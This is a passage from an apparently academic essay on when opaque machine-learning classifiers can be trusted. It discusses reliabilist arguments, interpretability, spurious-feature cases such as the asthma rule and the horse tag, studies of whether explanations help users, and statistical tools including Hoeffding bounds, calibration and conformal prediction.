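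Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. They add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on the people who build it. A hospital can reduce the first difference by freezing its model, but its patients and equipment can still change. The tests also differ, because a drug trial measures whether patients get better, while a test on held-out scans measures whether a classifier agrees with the labels. London's comparison therefore gives good support for trusting an unexplained algorithm that has improved patients' health in a trial, but much less for trusting one that has only scored well on old scans.

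Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, compare algorithms with people instead. They review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to reject it:

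1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, that concern is a mistake.

Even if the first premise is true, the second is doubtful. If judges and algorithms are equally opaque, perhaps we should demand better explanations for the decisions of both. They may also carry different risks even if they are equally opaque. People have long experience of how tired or prejudiced judges go wrong, and courts have appeals to deal with those errors. An algorithm may go wrong in ways that nobody expects, and if every court in a country uses the same one, it can repeat the same mistake in all of them. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a stricter standard for algorithms in some situations.

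Zerilli and colleagues still have a point when the choice is between an algorithm and the people it would replace. If the algorithm makes fewer serious errors and those people can't explain their decisions either, its opacity alone is a poor reason to reject it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the published arguments about medicine, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

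### Is it enough to run the system?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a system at will is both. Shen starts from Jacovi and colleagues' idea that people trust a system to meet a particular contract, and gives it a mathematical form. How trustworthy the system is on a contract is the probability that it will succeed, given the evidence about its behaviour. In simplified notation:

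$$P\big(S(f, T, \mathcal{P}) = 1 \mid B\big)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $\mathcal{P}$ is the population of cases that the contract covers, and $T$ is a set of tasks that measure how the system behaves on those cases. The rule $S$ returns 1 if those measurements amount to success and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the available evidence, which Shen calls behaviour certificates.

According to the argument for sufficiency, a contract concerns only behaviour, so someone who can run the system on any data can measure everything needed to evaluate trust and has no need to look inside. Shen also argues that looking inside is not sufficient, using ordinary software as an example. A programmer can trust a very simple program after reading it, but complex programs need tests, and nobody can determine the behaviour of some programs without running them. Shen adds that scientists and doctors also prefer experiments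 to theoretical arguments.

The argument for sufficiency assumes that the person has the right data and can score the results. A classifier for black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. A few thousand runs on a fair sample of future cases would give a good estimate of accuracy. But Shen accepts that sometimes there is no such sample before a system goes into use, or nobody can state the contract precisely. People then have to infer how the system will behave from other evidence, and Shen grants that interpretability is particularly useful here. In one case, an analysis found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can expect the classifier to miss sauce when there is no spoon, without first collecting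 photos to test it.

The claim that running the system is necessary also has limits. Shen applies it only to "many real problems" and says that inspection alone can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. Not everyone who trusts a system has to run it personally, either. A patient may have good grounds to trust the scan classifier because an auditor has tested it. Somebody still has to test most complex systems, and a test on a fair sample can support trust without any explanation, much as a reliabilist would say.

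### Rare but serious errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that reliability can't be just a matter of how often a system is right. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a program that identifies crime suspects from images of their faces. Suppose the program has almost always picked the right person, and then identifies someone innocent. One error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks an error this serious can still be a reason to stop calling the program reliable. He calls such failures "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

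Durán notes that a forensic expert could accept such an error as long as other evidence, above all DNA, could correct it. The problem becomes serious when there is no DNA and the court treats the program as a source of knowledge in its own right.

Durán's other example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight in 1996. Its guidance software had tried to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer, but the value was above 32,767, the largest that such an integer can hold. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking that it suited Ariane 5's different flight.

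These examples show different problems. The face program's error comes from the same population of cases as its successes, so the success rate is accurate but doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Ariane 5's failure was rare only if one counts the Ariane 4 flights. The same conversion would have failed on any flight where the velocity value exceeded the limit, so a good record on Ariane 4, where the value stayed within the limit, didn't show that the software would work on Ariane 5.

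A reliabilist can deal with the face program by demanding a higher success rate where errors do more harm, but the number of tests needed to prove that rate grows quickly. If a program makes no errors in 1,000 independent searches, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 searches would take about 30,000 searches without an error.

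Durán's own reply is that serious errors occur when one of the reliability indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing. People should find out what went wrong before they give up on the system, and respond according to the cause:

- If the error was a random fault, it counts as bad luck, and the system can keep its reputation. To find out, users can run the program again under similar conditions. If the same error comes back, it is probably systematic.
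- If conditions have changed, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. A face-identification program that worked on bare faces may fail on people in surgical masks, for example.
- If people have judged the system by the wrong standard and a better one is available, they must adopt the better one. Durán would have them judge the criminal-face network by theories of crime instead of measurements of faces.
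- If nobody had thought of the relevant standard, the experts concerned should debate the system's outputs and may overrule earlier judgements of its reliability. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged one patient because it counted prescriptions for the patient's pets.

Rerunning the program tells users little about most classifiers. A trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so almost all of its errors will look systematic. Durán also concedes that rerunning a system is not always possible, and treats Ariane 5 as a case of the wrong standard instead. The other responses are more useful, but they mostly come after an error has done harm. Anyone can see a surgical mask, but users may discover the problem with pet prescriptions only when a patient is wrongly flagged. Durán recommends extra scrutiny for critical outputs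 such as that flag, but accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

Choosing the right response also requires learning why the system failed. Investigators had to trace the Ariane 5 disaster to one conversion between number formats, and somebody had to discover whose prescriptions NarxCare was counting. Computational reliabilism therefore requires some understanding of how a system fails, even though it doesn't require an understanding of how the system produces correct results.

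Durán is more convincing in rejecting the idea that a single serious error always makes a system untrustworthy. By that standard, nobody could rely on a surgeon or a forensic laboratory. Humphreys also gives no test for telling serious errors from ordinary ones, and Durán leaves that decision to the relevant community. But a system that is still trusted after one serious error may make another, and nobody can predict when from a high success rate alone.

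### The cases behind the record

Durán prefers to define reliability by how a system would perform over "an appropriate range of cases", not just by its track record. This definition covers cases that have not come up yet, but someone has to decide which range is appropriate. According to Durán, Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, though reporters later found that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

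Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the objections to reliabilism. Every result belongs to several processes, which can differ in reliability. When the hospital's classifier B labels a scan from the older machine, the process could be "B labels a scan", which is right 80% of the time, or "B labels a scan from the older machine", which is right 61% of the time. Goldman's formula does not specify which figure determines whether the radiologist's belief is justified.

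Anyone who trusts a system on its record alone therefore has to assume that the record contains enough cases to reveal serious failures, that the recorded outcomes are correct, which they aren't for the unnecessary cancer operations, and that the cases resemble future ones. The last assumption is the hardest to check, because people who don't know what a system responds to can't tell which resemblances matter. For example, a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them will have a good record until someone shows it a husky in snow, which it will label a wolf.

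Continuous sampling can partly solve the problem. Suppose the hospital sends 50 randomly chosen scans a week to radiologists who have not seen the classifier's labels. The record will then reflect the hospital's current mix of patients and machines, and nobody needs to know which features matter. But even a year of perfect results, about 2,600 scans, could not rule out an error rate of one in a thousand. The method also needs a steady supply of similar cases whose answers someone can check, which a radiology department has but users of a general assistant usually lack.

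## What does understanding a model add, and do explanations supply it?

A hospital that regularly checks a random sample of its classifier's labels has a good idea of how accurate the classifier is, even without understanding how it works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpreting it would serve no purpose.

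Lipton argues that people ask for interpretation when a test doesn't measure everything they want from a model. An employer may want hiring software to find productive staff and also to be ethical and legal, but ethics is hard to turn into a number that a training algorithm can optimise. A police force may trust a crime forecast to be accurate, but not to account for racial bias in its data or for the effects of sending more officers to the same districts. So the value of understanding a model depends on how much the tests leave out, which can be a lot.

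### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 for distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

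The reason came from another model in the project, made of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had kept these patients' death rate low.

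The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they had no good way to find out what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

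In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that an uncorrected model of this kind would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs correcting only if doctors will use it to choose treatment.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers with excellent test scores on a standard collection of 9,963 photos. They used a method that divides the classifier's output $f(x)$ for an image among its pixels, so that the pixels' relevance scores $R_p$ add up to the output:

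$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap. On horse photos, the heatmaps for one classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the other, which used a different technique, highlighted the lower left corner of some photos. About a fifth of the horse photos had a small tag there that nobody had noticed, naming the photo's source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the second classifier's output for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the second classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

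The neural network had a fault of its own. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photos at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it only with a program that groups similar heatmaps.

Similar faults occur in medicine. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on the image's edges, the position of the patient's shoulders or text printed on the image.

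### Why held-out tests miss these faults

Held-out photos usually come from the same collection as the training photos. If a fifth of the horse photos in the collection carry a tag, about a fifth of those in the test set will too, and a classifier that uses the tag will score better for it. The test score therefore doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the horse or on something else that appears with horses throughout the collection.

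Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, measured how misleading this can be. They trained a classifier to tell online newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. They also trained a second version after removing many such clues, and tested both on web pages about the two subjects.

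| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| With many misleading clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by the held-out test would have chosen the worse classifier.

Testing on data from a different source exposed this fault without anyone looking inside the model. This partly supports Shen's view that being able to run a system is enough, but someone still has to think of collecting the right data, because new photos from the same source as the old ones may carry the same tag.

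The asthma rule is much harder to catch by testing. If a second hospital also sends its asthma patients to intensive care, the rule will hold there too, and correcting it will probably lower the model's score. The hospital needs to know who would die without the usual care, but its records only show who died with it. To collect that information directly, doctors would have to withhold care from some patients at random, which Caruana and colleagues note is usually unethical. The asthma case is the best answer to Lipton's challenge, because a reader of the model could find a dangerous fault that no acceptable test was likely to reveal.

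Inspection has limits too. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They might not have questioned a false pattern that matched their expectations. When Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on some of the old data, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. They suspected that early or aggressive treatment also explained these patterns, but they would have had to investigate to be sure.

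### Simulation, mechanism and link

People can understand a model in at least three ways, and may have one kind of understanding without the others.

Someone who understands a model may be able to simulate it, that is, work out its output for a new case. In Lipton's strict version, the person must be able to go through every calculation in a reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. Whether this is possible depends more on the model's size than on its type. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a decision tree with thousands of branches.

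They may instead know the mechanism, meaning what the model's parts respond to and how they combine. Someone who knows about the horse tag knows something important about the mechanism, but still can't calculate the classifier's output for a given photo. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable. On their view, a complete account of its calculations is still an explanation, even if nobody can take it in. This is a fair point about the word "explanation", but an explanation nobody can take in doesn't help a doctor make a decision.

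Finally, people may know how the features a model uses relate, in the real world, to what it predicts. An engineer could simulate the asthma rule perfectly without knowing that it holds because of intensive care. Even a single visible weight can mislead someone who lacks this knowledge. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

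Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation can run on a checkerboard with two kinds of coin. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow every move, but until researchers had evidence that preferences about neighbours affect where people live, the simulation showed only how segregation could arise, not why actual cities are segregated.

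Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photos of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. To Sullivan, this suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It offers hypotheses about disease, but not yet an understanding of its causes.
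- A third network guesses people's sexual orientation from photos on dating sites, and scored 91% for discrimination on men. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have no connection with those hormones.

Since opacity is the same in all three cases and understanding is not, Sullivan concludes that opacity can't be what makes the difference.

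Sullivan's account of what scientists can learn from a model is convincing, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to trust one. Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works. That understanding is hard to separate from understanding the phenomenon through the model. The science of moles supports the skin-cancer network only if the network is responding to the mole and not to something else in the photo. Sullivan suggests using image explanations to rule out models that rely on the wrong features, so people need accurate explanations and some knowledge of the mechanism before they can establish the link between the model and the phenomenon.

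### Readable models or explanations afterwards

One way to avoid inaccurate explanations is to use a model that doesn't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this approach. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, quote Rudin's definition of an interpretable model as one whose form developers have restricted so that it is useful to someone or fits what is known about the subject. Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model after the fact because the explanation only approximates what the model does.

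LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, shows what this means in practice. To explain one output, it hides random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variants that are close to the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$L_x(f, g) + C(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, and $g$ is the explanation, which might be a short weighted list of words. $L_x$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ on variants close to the input $x$, and $C$ is a penalty for complicated explanations. The formula can therefore favor a simpler explanation over a more accurate one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model.

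Caruana and colleagues' new model is a good example of the alternative. It predicts risk from a sum of terms:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

In this formula, $y$ is the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ is a fixed function that converts the predicted probability of death into a risk score. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a coloured grid for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 56 terms. Few people could simulate the whole model in their heads, but a doctor can look at each graph separately and redraw one that is wrong.

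The usual worry about readable models is that they are less accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared discrimination scores for predicting death from pneumonia, with 4,352 test patients, and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Sum of single-feature curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
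| Curves plus pairs of features | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model matched or beat the opaque ones on both tasks. The table contains no neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the best readable model. Choosing a readable model in the 1990s could still reduce performance considerably, as the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 on the project's other dataset shows.

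These results come from tables of data in which each column means something to a doctor. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a curve for each pixel would explain very little. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for much medical work, and prefers networks with some readable components, such as one for breast scans that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Grote and Buchholz argue that specifying what a model is for often settles the choice between accuracy and interpretability. That seems right for pneumonia risk, but there is much less evidence for it with images and text.

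Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends after-the-fact explanations as a tool for science, because scientists often learn from simplifications and an imperfect explanation can still suggest a hypothesis to test. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* similarly argues that people can understand an opaque model through descriptions that aren't strictly true, as they understand nature through idealised models. But a doctor looking at a heatmap usually doesn't know what it leaves out, whereas a physicist who ignores friction does. Oh also acknowledges a mathematical result showing that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves.

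The horse tag example supports Oh's side. A heatmap suggested that the tag mattered, and the researchers confirmed it by pasting the tag onto the Ferrari image. After that test, their conclusion no longer depended on whether the heatmap was faithful. Developers and auditors can run such experiments before a system goes into use. Rudin's objection is much stronger for a doctor who has only one scan and its heatmap, and can't run experiments while a patient waits.

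### Heatmaps that survive a broken model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised two simple tests for heatmaps, also called saliency maps. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it had no real pattern to learn. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change a great deal in both cases.

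Many heatmaps changed little when researchers altered the network they were meant to explain. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed tests for this. With most of the methods, the heatmap for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned from real labels or shuffled ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the network's weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another method whose heatmaps kept showing the outline of a bird as researchers randomised the network layer by layer.

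Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which finds outlines without using any trained model, produces pictures similar to such heatmaps. The heatmaps are still easy to believe, because someone who sees a bird's outline in one naturally concludes that the network relied on the bird.

Later work has questioned these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed on these. So a failure may be due to the test images as much as to the method. A pass doesn't prove much either, since a heatmap can change with the weights and still fail to show what the network uses. Researchers still use the randomisation test as a minimum requirement. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that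 the heatmaps of a new image classifier changed greatly when its developers randomised the weights.

### Explanations for people who are choosing a model

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people judge the system better. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photo contained snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing which parts of each photo had influenced its prediction.

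Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations helped the students find the fault, although the study had no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without explanations. It also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell from the drop in trust whether explanations make people more discerning or only more suspicious.

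The same researchers' experiment with the two newsgroup classifiers deals with the second problem, because participants had to pick the one that would work better in the real world. They were online workers with basic knowledge of religion and no particular expertise in machine learning. Most chose correctly after reading explanations of a few outputs, even though the other classifier had scored higher on held-out data. In a further experiment, workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and made the classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages.

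### Explanations for people who are using one

A user deciding whether to accept a single output has a different task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

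In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw no formula and were told that the model used eight features. Following the predictions more closely could have improved their own estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

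The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms in an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have spotted this from it, yet they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it. They also estimated the sale price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms less accurately, and people who had no model did best. A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results.

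The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. So transparency doesn't have to make people worse at catching errors, but it didn't make these participants better at it. They could predict the model's output and still not notice when it was wrong.

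Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will improve their results, whether or not it helps them tell good advice from bad.

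Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. People who also saw highlights showing which words had influenced the AI reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

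Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, so they tended to make people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily see most of its mistakes for themselves. On the beer reviews, 53% of workers found explanations written by experts useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but the experts' explanations did not lead to significantly better decisions.

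These participants were mostly laypeople doing short tasks, and experts such as radiologists might benefit more from explanations. But the results fit the rest of the evidence fairly well. Explanations have helped people who were looking for a fault in a model and knew enough about the subject to recognise one. There is much less evidence that explanations help people decide whether to accept a particular output, and a simple confidence figure may be just as useful for that.

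### Feeling able to predict

Users may also think they understand a system better than they do. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire with six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", which people rate from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with how well people could predict a system. The 200 participants studied 20 examples of how a classifier labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then predicted its labels for new sentences. The classifier had quirks that participants could learn, such as treating "don't" differently from "do not".

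There was almost no correlation (0.05) between how well people felt they could predict the classifier and how well they actually did. Making the classifier behave more randomly worsened their predictions but didn't make them feel any less able to predict it. People who saw explanations as heatmaps rated the classifier as more predictable than people who saw the same information as bar charts, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on how well they predicted. With only 25 people assigned to each version, the study could have missed a small benefit.

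In an analysis that took account of trust, time spent and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the classifier did so somewhat better. More trusting people made worse predictions.

Other recent work also gives little reason to expect a general benefit from explanations. Schuff and colleagues cite a review of 73 papers which found that researchers evaluate explanations in very different ways, and that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are not interchangeable. They also cite Haag's meta-analysis of AI decision aids, which found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well people performed their tasks. If a vendor replaces its bar charts with heatmaps, customers might therefore call its system more predictable without being any better at predicting what it does.

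## When can a narrow classifier be trusted?

A hospital can learn a great deal about its scan classifier by testing it, even if explanations do little to help a radiologist judge a single label. The classifier does one task and always gives one of a fixed set of labels. Each scan has a right answer, which a biopsy or a later scan can usually confirm, and the hospital has a steady supply of scans to sample fairly from.

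Few machine learning systems are this easy to test, and even some narrow classifiers lack one of these advantages. A bank, for example, finds out whether applicants repay a loan only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

### What a test proves

Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 10,000 test scans wrong, a measured error rate of 6%. Its true error rate, over all the scans it could meet from the same population, will be slightly different. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of a large gap:

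$$P\big(|\hat{e} - e| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

$\hat{e}$ is the measured error rate, $e$ is the true one, $n$ is the number of independent test cases, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the gap between the two rates. With 10,000 cases, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is between 4.6% and 7.4%, which is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate.

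The formula has no term that describes the classifier, so the margin is the same for a neural network with a billion weights as for a short, readable rule, and nobody has to understand the model to use the formula. The inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For an error rate near 6%, a more exact calculation gives a margin of only about half a percentage point.

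If a classifier's true error rate were 0.1%, its chance of classifying 3,000 independent cases correctly without a single error would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. A hospital that sees no errors in 3,000 such cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

| Independent test cases | Margin on either side of the measured error rate | Upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors |
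|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 2.5 points | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

A large test set may contain few examples from a particular group. If a hospital tests a classifier on 10,000 scans and only 100 come from children, it knows the error rate for children only to within about 14 percentage points, however precisely it knows the overall rate.

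These figures assume that the cases are independent. Ten scans of one patient are less informative than one scan from each of ten patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warns in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that ignoring such repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow.

The developer also must not use the test to choose the model. If a developer tries 100 versions on the same 10,000 scans and keeps the best, the margin has to widen from 1.4 to about 2 points to allow for the choice. The FDA recommends that manufacturers fix their analysis plan in advance and keep the test data hidden from the model's developers.

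### Calibrated probabilities

An error rate is an average over many scans, so it doesn't show how likely the classifier is to be right about the one a radiologist is reading. Most classifiers also produce a probability for each label, such as 91% for "tumour". Training doesn't guarantee that these probabilities match how often the labels are right, so someone has to check them against known outcomes.

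To check calibration, a developer groups held-out cases by their predicted probability and counts how many labels in each group were correct. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a weather service that forecast a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days. If it rained on 38 of them, the forecasts look well calibrated, but if it rained on only 20, they don't. Fifty days allow only a rough check, because 38 wet days would not be very surprising even if the true chance were 65%.

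If labels given 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the developer can adjust the probabilities to match the observed accuracy. But this correction works only for cases like those in the held-out data. On unfamiliar inputs, a neural network can still be very confident and wrong, as Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) point out in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*.

### Conformal prediction

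Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose the scan classifier has four labels (clear, infection, harmless nodule and tumour), and the hospital wants sets that contain the right label 90% of the time:

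1. Set aside 999 labelled scans that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Run the classifier on each one and subtract from 1 the probability it gave to the correct label. If it gave the correct label 0.83, the score is 0.17. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 900th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.72.
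4. For each new scan, keep every label whose score would be 0.72 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.28.

Suppose the classifier gives a new scan probabilities of 0.55 for tumour, 0.31 for harmless nodule, 0.10 for infection and 0.04 for clear. The set then contains tumour and harmless nodule. If a scan has a probability of 0.97 for clear, the set contains only clear. If all four labels have a probability of 0.25, the set is empty, although some versions of the method prevent this.

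In the general form given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the set for a new input $X$ is

$$C(X) = \{\, y : s(X, y) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

where $s(X, y)$ is the score that label $y$ would get. With $n$ calibration cases and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$-th smallest calibration score, rounding up if this isn't a whole number. For 999 cases and an error rate of 0.1, that is 1,000 × 0.9, or the 900th.

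To prove this, we rank the new scan and the 999 calibration scans together by the score of each scan's correct label. If the new scan is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct label.

The argument assumes that the 1,000 scans are exchangeable, meaning that every possible order of arrival is equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that it doesn't assume the classifier is any good. If the classifier's probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the right label 90% of the time, but they would contain 3.6 of the four labels on average. Smaller sets are more useful, so the hospital can judge the classifier by the size of its sets.

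### Groups and single cases

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital has only one calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that if it contains 1,000 cases, the hospital's actual rate will usually be between 88% and 92%.

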